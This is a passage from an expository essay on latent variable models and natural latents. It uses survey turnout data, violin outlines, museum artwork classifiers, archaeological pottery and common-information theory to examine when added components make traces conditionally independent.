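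Oberski first fitted a single latent variable with different numbers of classes. Four classes were best according to both BIC and CAIC, a related criterion. One class, with 75% of people, had voted in both elections. Another 9% had voted in neither, and 6% seemed to have voted in 2010 but not in 2006. The remaining 10% were hard to interpret. They tended to say at first that they had voted, then became more likely to admit that they hadn't.

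The model's four classes did not correspond to the four possible voting histories across two elections, even though the numbers match. It had the puzzling class instead of one for people who voted in 2006 but not in 2010.

The alternative model had two latents, one for each election, each with the values "voted" and "did not vote". The first three answers depended on the first latent and the last two on the second. Without direct links, this model fitted badly. Oberski calculated bivariate residuals for all ten pairs of answers, with bootstrap p-values adjusted for multiple testing, and added a link between the 2008 and 2009 answers. In the refitted model, the pair of 2008 and 2011 answers still had an adjusted p-value below 0.01, so Oberski linked them too. Both links are consistent with people remembering their first answer and trying not to contradict it.

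With the two links, no pair had an adjusted p-value below 0.01. The bootstrap p-value for the whole model was 0.052, which is adequate but only just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The final model has 15 free parameters, compared with 23 for the four-class model.

Each latent now stands for a real event, so the model's probabilities can be read as error rates. For the two elections, the model estimates that 1.9% and 2.4% of voters denied having voted, and that 73.9% and 78.0% of non-voters admitted not voting. American researchers who checked survey answers against voting records found that 0.2% to 1.2% of voters denied voting and 72.3% to 74.7% of non-voters admitted not voting. Oberski considers the estimates very close to these, which is fair for non-voters, but the estimated rates of false denial are at least one and a half times the highest American figure.

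The model's turnout estimate is nearly right for 2006, at 81%, but more than six points too high for 2010, at 82%. If non-voters were missing from the survey, no latent variable could correct for that.

Leaving out the two direct links changed how the model classified some people, so ignoring nuisance dependence can distort the latents. The same could happen with furniture. If a museum copied dealers' descriptions into half of its records, a search for more classes might return "chairs with copied descriptions" as a class of chair. Named variables for kind and style, plus a direct link between the description and the catalogue entry, would keep the copying from affecting the classification.

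But Oberski had several advantages that a furniture historian lacks. Oberski knew in advance that there were two elections with two possible values each, whereas nobody knows how many furniture styles there are. Each survey question was about one election, but a chair's materials depend on its kind, style, era and maker all at once, which makes the components harder to separate. Official turnout and voting records also provided an outside check. Dated invoices and makers' stamps could do this for some furniture, but not all of it. Oberski recommends the method only when the modeller knows what they are looking for, and thinks adding classes may be better for exploratory work.

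### Latent tree models

Latent tree models are the general form of the hierarchy. The traces are the leaves of the tree and the latents are usually its inner nodes, with exactly one path between any two variables. The ordinary latent class model is the star-shaped case, with one latent in the middle. As Zwiernik (2017), in *Latent tree models*, notes, the family also includes many of the models that biologists use to reconstruct how species are related. The joint probability has one factor for each variable, conditional on its parent in the tree:

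P(V1, …, Vm) = P(V1 | parent of V1) × … × P(Vm | parent of Vm)

The root variable has no parent, so its factor is an unconditional probability. In a simple furniture tree, kind could be the parent of style, overall shape and the record of use. Style could be the parent of frame material and date, which would account for the dependence between them that remains once kind is known.

A nested hierarchy is a special case of a latent tree in which each latent determines the one above it, as a model determines its maker. Zhang (2002) points out in *Hierarchical Latent Class Models for Cluster Analysis* that the levels of a nested hierarchy are the same clustering at different resolutions, while the latents in other latent trees can sort the same objects in unrelated ways.

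Mourad and colleagues give an example from a survey in which 463 people in Denmark said how well they knew 11 beers. The fitted tree had three latents, one mainly related to small local beers, another to the two big mass-market beers, and the third to a group of three that included Heineken. Each latent divides the same people differently, but the divisions overlap. Among those who knew the Heineken group best, 89% were also in the class of regular drinkers of the mass-market beers.

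Zhang's algorithm searches for a tree, starting with one latent connected to every trace. At each step it tries adding a latent, removing one or reconnecting part of the tree, and keeps the change that gives the best score. If frame material and date are still dependent among chairs, the search may add a latent parent for the two traces, which a historian might recognise as style.

The number of traces limits what such a search can find. A latent needs at least three neighbours, because the modeller can replace a latent that has only two with a direct link between those two. The most values a latent can usefully have is the product of its neighbours' numbers of values divided by the largest of those numbers, however many objects the archive holds. For example, a style latent connected to kind (5 values), frame material (3 values) and a yes-or-no trace for ornament can usefully have at most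 5 × 3 × 2 / 5 = 6 values.

The data also cannot show which latent belongs at the top. Zhang proves that moving the root from one latent to another gives an equivalent model, so "kind, then style" and "style, then kind" fit equally well. The modeller has to choose between them using knowledge of furniture and the purpose of the classification. Each trace in a tree has only one parent, so a tree cannot represent every tuple. If a photograph shows both kind and style, the modeller must divide it into smaller traces or attach it to a latent that combines the two.

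Fit alone may not establish that a latent is needed. For one real dataset with 42 variables and 4,000 observations, Mourad and colleagues report a BIC of about −49,600 for a single latent and −36,000 for the best latent tree, a figure they took from earlier work. A tree of direct links with no latents scored −36,400. Direct links therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement over the single latent, but they don't provide a concept to use.

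### Labels computed from the traces

Adding a component can also create dependence. Suppose that half of a museum's chairs have metal frames, half have leather seats, and the two are independent. A cataloguing program labels a chair "matched" if it has both features or neither, and "mixed" if it has just one. The label L is the exclusive-or of the two traces. Without the label, the frame gives no information about the seat. But among mixed chairs a metal frame means that the seat isn't leather, and among matched chairs it means that the seat is. So I(X1; X2) = 0, but

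I(X1; X2 | L) = H(X1 | L) − H(X1 | X2, L) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

This is the most that two binary traces can share, and all of it comes from the label.

Style labels rarely behave this badly, but a milder version of the problem is easy to produce. Suppose software chooses between two styles by majority vote of three binary traces. If the traces are independent coin tosses, holding the label fixed creates about 0.12 bits of dependence between each pair. If each trace instead indicates a real style correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, holding the label fixed reduces the dependence between each pair from 0.32 bits to about 0.01. A computed label can therefore work well when the traces reflect a real style, and is most harmful when they don't.

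A modeller can make the same mistake with a fitted latent class model by assigning each object to its most likely class and then testing for dependence within the classes, because the assigned class, like the majority vote, is a function of the traces. It is better to compare the observed counts with the model's predictions, as the bivariate residual does. If the only available style label was computed by software, the modeller should test it on traces the software did not use.

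### When to stop adding components

The most direct test of another component is whether it improves the fit to held-out objects. The modeller fits each candidate model to part of the archive, then sums the log-probabilities it assigns to the traces of the remaining objects. Very fine divisions can match the objects used for fitting perfectly but predict new ones badly, so they score poorly on this test. Chairs of the same design should all go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the held-out set will contain near-copies of chairs used for fitting, and a model that has only memorised the archive will score well.

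BIC uses the whole archive, with no held-out objects. It favours a direct link between two binary traces if N times their conditional mutual information exceeds ½ log N. For 500 chairs the threshold is about 0.009 bits, far below the 0.32 bits in the noisy example. For 10,000 chairs it is only 0.0007 bits, so BIC lets in smaller effects as an archive grows. In *Deciding on the Starting Number of Classes of a Latent Class Tree*, van den Bergh, van Kollenburg and Vermunt (2018) report that large datasets often lead to many classes, some of which differ in ways too specific to be interesting.

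Latent variables also make parameters harder to count. Two binary traces with an unlabelled two-valued latent have five parameters, but their two-by-two table has only three free proportions, so at least two parameters are redundant. Zhang and Kocka (2004), in *Effective Dimensions of Hierarchical Latent Class Models*, cite studies in which BIC worked reasonably well for latent trees, and sometimes better when its parameter count, d, left out redundant parameters. Other criteria impose different penalties and can favour different models. Statistical Innovations' *C. Determining the number of classes/clusters*, a course page from a software company, attributes these disagreements to the criteria's different assumptions.

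Modellers can settle some of these disagreements by considering which classes are interpretable. Van den Bergh and colleagues use latent class trees, which split one class at a time into two. The modeller can reject any split that has no useful meaning and keep the parent class. A furniture historian might accept a split between Art Deco and mid-century chairs but reject one between well-lit and badly lit photographs.

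Splitting into two classes can mislead when there are three equally distinct styles. The first split separates two of them and spreads the third across both branches. The next round then produces four classes, which may not match any real style. Van den Bergh and colleagues therefore allow more than two branches at the first split. To choose the number, they compare the gain in fit from each extra class with the gain from going from one class to two.

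Interpretability is the easiest test to pass by accident, because a historian can usually think of something common to any group of chairs. The test is stricter if the historian lists the acceptable components and their values before seeing the results. The modeller should also set a limit on dependence in advance, perhaps 0.01 bits per pair. They can then add listed components one at a time, stopping when every pair is within the limit or the next component no longer improves the held-out fit. If some pairs still exceed the limit at that point, it is better to report the remaining dependence than to invent a component to absorb it.

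## Testing composite latents on real artifacts

A full test of a composite latent needs at least two traces of each object, component labels from another source, and a measure of how much the traces still depend on each other given those labels. Most of the studies that come close use only one trace, usually a photograph, and measure how well it predicts a label such as the maker. High accuracy isn't evidence of mediation. In the chair-and-lamp example, the photograph predicts the kind perfectly, but kind still leaves 1 bit of dependence between the photograph and the catalogue entry.

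Prediction studies can still help a modeller to rule components out. For two traces and a style S,

I(X1; X2 | K) − I(X1; X2 | K, S) = I(X1; S | K) − I(X1; S | K, X2) ≤ I(X1; S | K)

The left side is the dependence that style removes. The right side is how much information the first trace gives about style among objects of one kind, and the same limit holds for the second trace. A component therefore can't remove more dependence between two traces than the information either trace gives about that component. In the noisy example, the photograph gives 0.53 bits about style, and adding style removes 0.32 bits of dependence. A classifier's accuracy is only a rough guide to this limit, since a better classifier might extract more information about style from the same photograph.

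### Violin outlines

Violins are a good place to start because dealers care a lot about who made them and when. *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin* (Chitwood, 2014) used photographs from an auction database to measure the outlines of more than 9,000 violins, violas, cellos and double basses from 400 years. The method approximates each outline with 22 ellipses, each adding finer detail, and records four numbers per ellipse, for a total of 88 per instrument. It also rescales every outline to the same size.

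Chitwood first checked whether the outline reveals the kind, using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that best separate labelled groups:

| Instrument | Number | Recognised from outline | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | 7,614 | 98.4% | Viola (64) |
| Viola | 601 | 27.8% | Violin (377) |
| Cello | 1,098 | 79.4% | Violin (184) |
| Double bass | 31 | 90.3% | Cello (3) |

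The classification put 92% of the instruments in the right group, but calling everything a violin would have scored 81%, so information is a fairer measure. Knowing only how common each instrument is in this collection leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty about the kind, and Chitwood's classification reduces that to 0.48 bits. The outline is therefore a much worse guide to kind than the photographs of chairs and lamps were. This is partly because the rescaling removes size, the easiest clue. Violas also have no standard shape, and many are nearly identical to violins apart from their size.

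The rest of the analysis covers violins only. Chitwood used a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether a factor explains more of the variation in several measurements than chance would. Maker and year were both highly significant. City was not significant when maker entered the model first, but it would have received credit if it had entered first, which is the order-of-entry problem in real data. Chitwood left city out because most makers worked in only one city and each city had few makers.

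With thousands of violins, even a small effect is statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more. The published statistic for maker implies that maker explains an average of 9.2% of the variation in each independent direction of shape. Assigning about 6,200 violins to the 379 makers at random would already give 6.1%. But the average gives tiny wiggles in the outline as much weight as its main proportions, so maker may explain far more of what an expert would notice.

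After accounting for maker, year explains 3.3% of the variation in the direction of shape most closely related to it, compared with about 1.5% expected by chance. If all makers followed the same straight-line trend, as the model assumes, and errors were normally distributed, 3.3% would be equivalent to about 0.02 bits. By the inequality above, adding year to maker could then remove at most that much dependence between the outline and any other trace. The true limit could be higher because makers changed their designs in different ways. Stradivari, for example, kept drawing new outlines and making new moulds.

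### Copying between makers

The shape feature that best separates the makers also varies with date. Chitwood averaged the feature and the date over each maker's violins and found a rank correlation of −0.61 between the two averages. Much of this correlation comes from the earliest and latest violins. Those from before about 1650, nearly all from Brescia in northern Italy, have very high values, and many from after about 1800 have low ones.

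Antonio Stradivari of Cremona was the first to make violins with low values, long before they became common. Nicolas Lupot and Jean-Baptiste Vuillaume, who helped start the later trend in Paris, were known for copying Stradivari. Vuillaume did so because he had found that new violins sold badly unless they looked like old Italian ones. Eugenio Degani, by contrast, was making violins with high values like those of Brescian violins in the early 20th century. A modeller who used era instead of maker would get all of these wrong.

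Chitwood also tested how often the outline identifies the maker of a violin. Among 48 makers with more than 45 violins each, the method recognised 78.6% of Giovanni Paolo Maggini's violins and 62% of Stradivari's. It recognised only 19.5% of Lupot's and 8.2% (6 out of 73) of Vincenzo Panormo's. Chitwood mentions no held-out instruments, so these figures may be too high.

Chitwood attributes the low scores to copying, and Hart, an earlier violin historian, does call Panormo and Lupot faithful copyists of Stradivari. But a low score doesn't prove copying, because a maker whose outlines vary a lot or happen to be average would also be hard to recognise. Pietro Guarneri of Venice had the second-lowest score, 15.1%, even though another book that Chitwood quotes lists him among the makers who each created their own form.

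Copying matters most for mediation when one maker copied several others. Hart says that Panormo and Lupot mainly followed Stradivari's patterns but also imitated those of Guarneri and Amati. If Panormo copied the sound-holes along with the outline, the two traces would stay dependent even given the kind, maker and year. Suppose half of his violins followed Stradivari and half Amati, and that the outline and the sound-holes each indicated the right model 90% of the time, with independent errors. The two traces would then share 0.32 bits given kind, maker and year, as in the noisy example.

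The missing component here is the pattern the maker followed. Chitwood's cluster analysis suggests some values for it. The average outlines of the 48 makers fell into four clusters, named after Maggini, Amati, Stainer and Stradivari, and all three copyists were in the Stradivari cluster. A component with four values is far simpler than one with 379, and a dealer could easily write "Stradivari pattern" on an index card.

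I would not rely on the number four, though, because this kind of clustering produces a tree that an analyst can cut into any number of groups. Averaging also hides the variation that matters most for a copyist, since a maker who alternated between two patterns would show up as one average violin between them.

Family is another candidate. Makers with at least one relative in the collection made 54.1% of the violins, and relatives often fell close together in the tree. Three of the four Gaglianos were closer to each other than to anyone else, and Degani's nearest neighbours included his son Giulio, but the Guarneris split between two clusters. In a model of these violins, family, year and the interaction between them were all significant, so different families changed in different ways over time, which a tuple with only main effects would not capture.

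Family can't add anything to a latent that already contains the maker, because the maker determines the family. It is useful as a substitute that needs less information, for instance when a label gives only a surname. The model that includes family leaves out the individual makers, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from family itself. Apprenticeship is the most likely mechanism, since sons often trained in their fathers' workshops.

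All of this concerns a single trace, the outline. Chitwood didn't test whether it is independent of the sound-holes, varnish or label once the maker and year are known. Other traces may well have a different history. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, contrasts Chitwood's outlines with a study of the sound-holes of 470 instruments. The sound-holes lengthened over the centuries, which made the instruments more powerful, whereas the outlines seem to have followed taste. A researcher could test whether the two are independent, given maker and year, by photographing both on the same violins. Chitwood's published data would allow a partial test, with the upper and lower halves of each outline as two traces.

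### Museum artworks

Museum catalogues already label objects with most of the components a modeller might want. The Rijksmuseum challenge, which the Amsterdam museum's collection made possible in 2014, asked researchers to predict the artist, type, material and date of 112,039 objects from photographs. Strezoski and Worring (2017), in *OmniArt*, tried predicting all four with one neural network, on the theory that the labels inform one another. A painting from 1635 can't be a Van Gogh, for example. They compared this joint network with a separate network for each label and with the original 2014 method, which used image features that people had designed by hand:

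| Task | 2014 method | Separate networks | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist (374 named artists) | 66.5% | 63.9% | 67.0% |
| Artist (with an "unknown" class) | 52.8% | 50.3% | 52.2% |
| Type (average precision) | 91.4% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Material (average precision) | 94.7% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Date (average error) | 72.4 years | 71.2 years | 70.1 years |

The joint network beat the separate ones every time by small margins, but the 2014 method still did better when "unknown" was included as an artist. On the researchers' own larger collection of 432,217 objects, also called OmniArt, joint training raised accuracy for 390 artists from 60.7% to 64.5%.

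Garcia, Renoust and Nakashima (2019), in *Context-Aware Embeddings for Automatic Art Analysis*, found a larger gain for artists. Training one network on type, school, period and artist together raised its accuracy on artists from 51.5% to 60.3%. But giving a network computer-written captions of the paintings raised it to 60.7%, so the gain may come from any extra information rather than specifically from the links between artist, school and period.

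Either way, these results show that artist, material and date go together, so a modeller has to allow for dependence among the components. They don't show whether two traces are independent once the components are known. One could partly test this with Strezoski and Worring's data, without any photographs, by treating material and date as traces and checking whether they are independent given artist and type.

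Garcia and colleagues ran one experiment with two traces, a painting's image and a text about it. They gave people a written comment on a painting, with its title and attributes, and asked them to pick the painting out of ten. When all ten were of the same type, such as portraits or landscapes, people chose correctly 71.4% of the time and the best model 68.0%, compared with 10% for guessing. Being right 68% of the time among ten equally likely options requires at least 1.4 bits of information, so the text and the image share at least that much even when the type is fixed.

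Some of this strong dependence must come from components the experiment did not hold fixed, because the text included the artist, school and period. A follow-up could draw all ten paintings from the same artist and period. Success would probably fall but stay well above 10%, because a comment that mentions a shipwreck would still identify the painting that shows one.

The mistakes made by Strezoski and Worring's network also show a workshop effect. The network often confused Jan Luyken, a Dutch book illustrator of the late 17th century, with his son and pupil Caspar. The two often worked together with the same techniques and materials, and almost all the works it confused date from the years when both were active. It did better on the father's early work and the son's late work. Adding era to the latent therefore helps separate them only for the years when they weren't working side by side.

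### What recent AI models read from a photograph

More recent studies test vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?* (Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues, 2024) tested four early models on the style, author and period of paintings. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 identified the style of 69% of a set of early modern paintings and Qwen3 71%, with five styles to choose from. Both correctly identified the style of only about half of the Rococo paintings.

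Makers are harder to identify. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) showed six models almost 40,000 paintings by 128 artists and asked whether each was a real painting by a named artist, sometimes the right one and sometimes not. The two best models answered a little over 70% of both kinds of question correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the others, one tended to reject every name and another to accept every name. The researchers then had image generators imitate each artist. With one generator, most of the models were clearly more likely to accept an imitation as genuine when the question named the artist it imitated. These models were judging the maker by style, which can pass from one maker to another, as it did from Stradivari to Lupot.

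Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a whole composite in *Pothen*. They gave nine models photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and asked for the title, culture, period, place of origin and maker. Each model got all five right for between 2.13% and 7.87% of objects. All nine were small or older models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

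If correct answers had been independent across the five fields, the models would have got all five right for only 0.57% to 3.12% of objects. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models recognize a few objects as a whole. I find this unconvincing for at least one of the models.

GPT-4.1-mini got all five fields right for 57 objects, but its output included recognition claims for only 16 specific objects, and the researchers could confirm just three. A simpler explanation than recognition is that some objects are easier than others and the fields overlap. For example, a model that correctly labels a vase Chinese will usually get its place of origin right too.

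When a model named the maker correctly, it got at least one other field wrong 83.52% of the time. One model correctly attributed a dish to the Union Porcelain Works, an American firm, but called the dish European and gave its origin as France or Germany. Another attributed an American celery vase to a Dutch Delftware workshop. American potters had imitated European styles, and the models mostly relied on style. *CArtBench* (2026) reports similar trouble with objects from the Palace Museum in Beijing. Nine models did much worse when they had to infer a period from a style, and were close to chance at judging authenticity among objects that look alike.

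Jiang and colleagues also tested two models without the photographs, giving them only the museum's name and the object's title. GPT-4.1-mini got the culture right for 31.5% of objects, compared with 60.3% from the photograph. Some titles indicate the culture, such as "Kylix", a Greek drinking cup. For objects with a named maker, the model's accuracy on the maker fell from 15.6% to 1.2%. This suggests that culture could explain a fair amount of the dependence between title and photograph, but that maker could explain very little, because the title hardly reveals it. The study doesn't measure that dependence directly.

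### Pottery and stone tools

Archaeologists often sort pottery into a hierarchy. They group pottery with similar clay and finish into broad wares, then divide wares into types, often by decoration, and types into varieties. Pottery also has very different kinds of traces, including shape, decoration and chemistry.

The closest thing to a real mediation test uses sherds from Wacheqsa, part of the site of Chavín de Huántar in Peru. *Changes in ware–decoration associations in ceramic assemblages from Wacheqsa, Chavín de Huántar* examines two traces of each sherd, its ware and the technique of its decoration, such as incision or stamping. The sherds come from several excavated contexts, which are rough proxies for era and place. The analysis fits a model in which ware and technique can be linked, but only equally strongly in every context. It then compares how badly the model fits the real data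 with how badly it fits 9,999 artificial datasets generated from the model.

For the three later contexts, none of the artificial datasets fitted the model as badly as the real one. Independence within every context is the special case of this model where the link is always zero, so the result rules out independence too. Context does not mediate between ware and decoration. The later contexts also had broadly similar proportions of each technique, so a researcher who looked only at decoration could easily have missed the change.

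The test doesn't establish the cause, since different workshops might have decorated different wares, or fashions might have changed within a context. Counting sherds may also exaggerate the evidence, because a pot that broke into ten decorated pieces can contribute ten matching pairs of ware and technique. The analysis doesn't identify individual makers or workshops, so it can't show whether a larger composite would have worked.

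Type is an awkward component to add because it depends on expert judgement. In *Evaluating consistency in typology and classification* (1998), Whittaker, Caulkins and Kamp note that archaeologists rarely test whether they use a typology consistently. Their own test of a well-established typology found both agreement and disagreement. In *Applications of deep learning to decorated ceramic typology and classification*, Pawlowicz and Downum faced the same problem with Tusayan White Ware, a painted pottery from the American Southwest. Four experts classified more than 3,000 images of sherds, and the researchers trained a neural network on the consensus (*Using computer science to classify potsherds*, Current Archaeology, 2021). The network was about as accurate as the experts, and sometimes more accurate.

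That result is useful for sorting sherds, but it can't support a claim about mediation. The experts assigned the types by looking at the painted designs, so the type is a label computed from the trace, and the network has learned to compute it too. The same is true of most image classifiers of pottery. *Computational Ceramicology* (2019) describes one that ranked the right class in its top ten, out of 65, for almost 74% of sherds. In *Classifying organisms and artefacts by their outline shapes*, a classifier scored 0.971 out of 1 at sorting outlines of classical vases, while three experts averaged 0.847. However, the classifier was trained on labelled outlines, and the experts had to rely on what they already knew.

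Chemistry is a better check on type because painted designs are not defined by trace elements. *Combination of Total-Reflection X-Ray Fluorescence Method and Chemometric Techniques for Provenance Study* predicts the type of ancient pottery from its chemical composition with 89.3% accuracy, after leaving out six outliers. A separate classifier predicts the site with 84.4% accuracy. Type therefore seems to link decoration with chemistry, but perhaps only because each type was common at particular sites with particular clays. One type shares its name, Ust-Karenga, with a site. Testing whether chemistry still predicts type among pots from a single site would help to settle this.

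Archaeologists have long used latent class analysis. Moustaki and Papageorgiou (2004), in *Latent class models for mixed outcomes with applications in archaeometry*, extended it to data that combine measurements and categories, as lists of traces usually do. Timbrell, Grove and Scerri (2026), in *Assessing the potential of latent class modelling for classifying stone artefacts*, fitted latent classes to the attributes of stone tools from northern Africa and Arabia. The classes matched the experts' typology no better than ordinary clustering did. The model fitted much better than randomly generated structure, which is good evidence that the attributes are related, but showing that they are independent within each class would require much stronger evidence.

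The table lists what the main studies tested:

| Study | Traces | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chitwood | Outline | Effects of maker, year and family on one trace |
| Strezoski and Worring | Photograph | Prediction of labels |
| Garcia and colleagues | Photograph and text | Prediction of labels, and matching of the two traces within a type |
| Jiang and colleagues | Photograph, or title alone | Prediction of labels |
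| Pawlowicz and Downum | Photograph | Prediction of labels |
| Wacheqsa pottery | Ware and decoration | Dependence between the two traces within contexts |
| Timbrell and colleagues | Several tool attributes | Fit of latent classes and match with a typology |

None of these studies tested whether several traces are independent given a composite of kind, style, era and maker. Garcia and colleagues fixed only the type of painting, and the Wacheqsa analysis fixed only the context. Both found that some dependence between traces remained.

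### Cars and shared platforms

Cars would suit a full test very well. Manufacturers and registration documents record make, model, year and body type, so a modeller doesn't have to infer them from the photograph. The traces could include the outline, the engine, the list of parts and the text of a sales advertisement.

The main complication is that manufacturers share platforms, which include the underlying structure and many of the mechanical parts. For example, Toyota and Subaru jointly developed the Toyota 86 and the Subaru BRZ, which are nearly the same car. Suppose one make sells equal numbers of two coupes in the same year, built on different platforms, each with its own wheelbase and engine. Conditioning on make, year and body type then leaves 1 bit of dependence between wheelbase and engine, which is removed by adding the car's model.

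But a hierarchy that puts model under make treats the 86 and the BRZ as unrelated. Platform works better as a separate component that can be shared across makes. It is like the pattern that a violin maker copied, except that both carmakers chose to share the platform and the sharing is documented.

### What the named components leave out

Even with the right maker, pattern and date, an object's traces may still be dependent because its later history affected several of them. For example, luthiers used to cut down violins that didn't match a standard size. *A discussion about violin reduction* (2024) studies two features that this can change, the contour lines of the arched plates and a groove that runs around their edge. Since one reduction can alter both, they would stay dependent among violins by the same maker from the same year. In *Identification of Violin Reduction via Contour Lines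 Classification*, Beghin, Ceulemans and Glineur (2025) examined 25 instruments and could tell reduced violins from unreduced ones to some degree. Some violins had changed much more than others, so "reduced" is hard to treat as a yes-or-no component.

Production batches cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. A pottery might change its clay and its glaze in the same month, halfway through a decade. If the latent records only the decade, clay and glaze share up to 1 bit of information given kind, style, era and maker. Recording the year would remove most of this shared information but would require ten times as many eras. A modeller could instead merge clay and glaze into one trace.

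Descriptions of artifacts also reflect who wrote them. *A quantitative analysis of Final Palaeolithic/earliest Mesolithic cultural taxonomy and evolution* compares prehistoric European cultures using descriptions from many experts. The cultures that consistently grouped together were often close in place and time, but in most cases the same experts had also described them, so the analysis can't fully separate a shared tradition from a shared describer. The cultures also group quite differently by range of tools than by method of making blades, so a single "culture" component may not explain both.

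The last source of dependence is the individual object. A crack in a violin may appear in both its photograph and its condition report, and a shipwreck may appear in both a painting and its title. No component that covers many objects can account for such details. Giving every object its own value would account for them, but the latent would then be an inventory number, which is again a trivial mediator. It is better to choose, before measuring anything, traces that leave these details out, such as the style visible in the photograph or the material in the catalogue.

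## Checking whether each trace still reveals the enlarged latent

A composite latent that makes the traces independent has passed only one of the two tests for a natural latent. The other is redundancy, and adding components can only make it harder to pass. When a modeller adds style S to kind K, the redundancy error for a trace Xi becomes

H(K, S | Xi) = H(K | Xi) + H(S | K, Xi)

The second term is never negative, so the error never falls. It stays the same only if the trace already shows an object's style once its kind is known.

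Rich traces reveal kind well, but thin ones such as a rescaled outline do not, because rescaling makes a viola look like a violin. Style and maker are harder to recover. If the best possible guess is right with probability a, at least log2(1/a) bits of uncertainty remain. If no classifier could beat the 49% accuracy that Aggarwal and colleagues achieved for style, a photograph would leave at least 1.03 bits of uncertainty about it. If GPT-4.1-mini's 1.2% accuracy at identifying makers from titles alone were also the best possible, at least 6.4 bits would remain. Better models would lower both figures.

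### The largest redund and the smallest mediator

The largest redund is the one with the highest entropy, so it is the most detailed latent that every trace still reveals. The smallest mediator is the one with the lowest entropy. For a die of unknown bias, the two are approximately the same variable. As *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* explains, the bias is the smallest summary of the information 1,000 rolls give about the next 1,000, and also the largest piece of information that anyone can work out from either batch alone.

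The redund with the most entropy determines every other redund. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, a post on the same research programme, gives a short proof. Suppose Z is the redund with the most entropy and Y is any other. Every trace determines both, so the pair (Z, Y) is also a redund and can't have more entropy than Z. Y therefore adds no entropy to Z, so Z determines Y.

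Any mediator determines any redund, so the smallest mediator has at least as much entropy as the largest redund. If the two entropies are equal, the mediator contains nothing beyond the redund, so they are the same variable, which is a natural latent. If the mediator has more entropy, no exact natural latent exists.

In the exact version of the chair-and-lamp example, the record of use shows only the kind, so the largest redund over all three traces is the kind, K, with 1 bit. The photograph and the catalogue entry always match, so they are independent given a latent only if the latent determines them completely. Every mediator must therefore determine both kind and style, and the smallest is (K, S), with 2 bits. The smallest mediator is 1 bit larger than the largest redund, so the three traces have no natural latent.

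Without the record of use, the remaining traces are the photograph and the catalogue entry, which each show both the kind and the style. (K, S) is then a redund as well as a mediator, so it is natural over those two traces.

### Common information

Information theorists studied very similar quantities in the 1970s. Gács and Körner (1973), in *Common information is far less than mutual information*, measured what two variables have in common by the entropy of their largest redund:

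C_GK(X1; X2) = max H(f1(X1)), where f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1

Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, looked instead for the mediator that contains the least information about the two variables:

C_W(X1; X2) = min I(X1, X2; Λ), where X1 and X2 are independent given Λ

Suppose one curator has only the photographs and another has only the catalogue entries. Gács and Körner's quantity is the most information per object that both can write down separately and still agree on. Now suppose one forger makes photographs and another, in a separate room, writes catalogue entries, and the two sets must go together as convincingly as the real ones. Wyner's quantity is the fewest bits per object that the forgers' shared instructions can contain, at least when they forge a great many objects.

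To find the largest redund of two traces, the modeller draws a line between each value of the photograph and each value of the catalogue entry that can occur with it, then sorts the values into connected groups. The group a value belongs to is the largest redund. Ahlswede and Körner (2006) point out in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources* that the result depends only on which combinations are impossible, not on how likely the others are.

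This makes the exact definition very fragile. In the noisy version of the example, any style in the photograph can occur with any style in the catalogue entry, so the largest redund is only K. That would be true even if each trace were wrong about only one object in a million, which would give style a redundancy error of about 0.00002 bits. And if a chair's photograph could ever end up with a lamp's catalogue entry, the groups for chairs and lamps would merge and the common information would drop to zero. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that Gács and Körner's quantity can jump like this, while Wyner's changes smoothly with the probabilities. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, add that Gács and Körner's quantity is zero for most pairs of variables. For real archives, measuring errors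 in bits is much more useful than asking whether an exact redund exists.

Mutual information always lies between the two quantities:

C_GK(X1; X2) ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C_W(X1; X2)

Ahlswede and Körner thought "common information" was a misleading name for Wyner's quantity because it can exceed the mutual information. They also proved that if either Wyner's quantity or the Gács–Körner common information equals the mutual information, the other does too. This happens exactly when the two traces have a natural latent. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) already used the two conditions that define a natural latent, and said that a variable that meets them "perfectly resolves" the other two variables.

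For the photograph and the catalogue entry in the noisy example, the three values are 1 bit, 1.32 bits and 1.74 bits. The last comes from a formula for independent noisy readings of a two-valued variable. *Wyner's Common Information* (Xu, Liu and Chen, 2013) gives this formula and shows that the variable itself, here the true style, is the mediator that contains the least information about the readings.

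Another mediator has lower entropy, though. Suppose the latent puts 39% of chairs in a class that both traces always describe as Art Deco, and the rest in a class that each trace independently describes as Art Deco 18% of the time. This latent reproduces the data exactly but has an entropy of 0.96 bits instead of 1. So with noisy traces, which mediator is smallest depends on how the modeller measures size. Neither version is a function of every other mediator, since only a natural latent is.

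Xu and colleagues also prove that adding variables never lowers Wyner's quantity and never raises Gács and Körner's. In the exact example, adding the record of use leaves Wyner's at 2 bits and lowers Gács and Körner's from 2 bits to 1. Adding traces therefore makes a natural latent harder to find, even if every trace is accurate.

### Where the two errors trade off

*Maximum redund=Maximal redund* divides latents into three ranges of entropy, with boundaries at the entropy of the largest redund and the entropy of the smallest mediator. Below the first boundary, a modeller can add detail that every trace reveals, which reduces the mediation error without increasing the redundancy errors. Above the second, the modeller can remove detail and reduce the redundancy errors without creating any dependence. Reducing one kind of error increases the other only between the two boundaries. A natural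 latent exists when this middle range is empty, and an approximate one exists when it is small.

For two traces and a latent computed from them, the standard identities for entropy show how the errors are linked:

H(Λ | X1) + H(Λ | X2) − I(X1; X2 | Λ) = H(Λ) − I(X1; X2)

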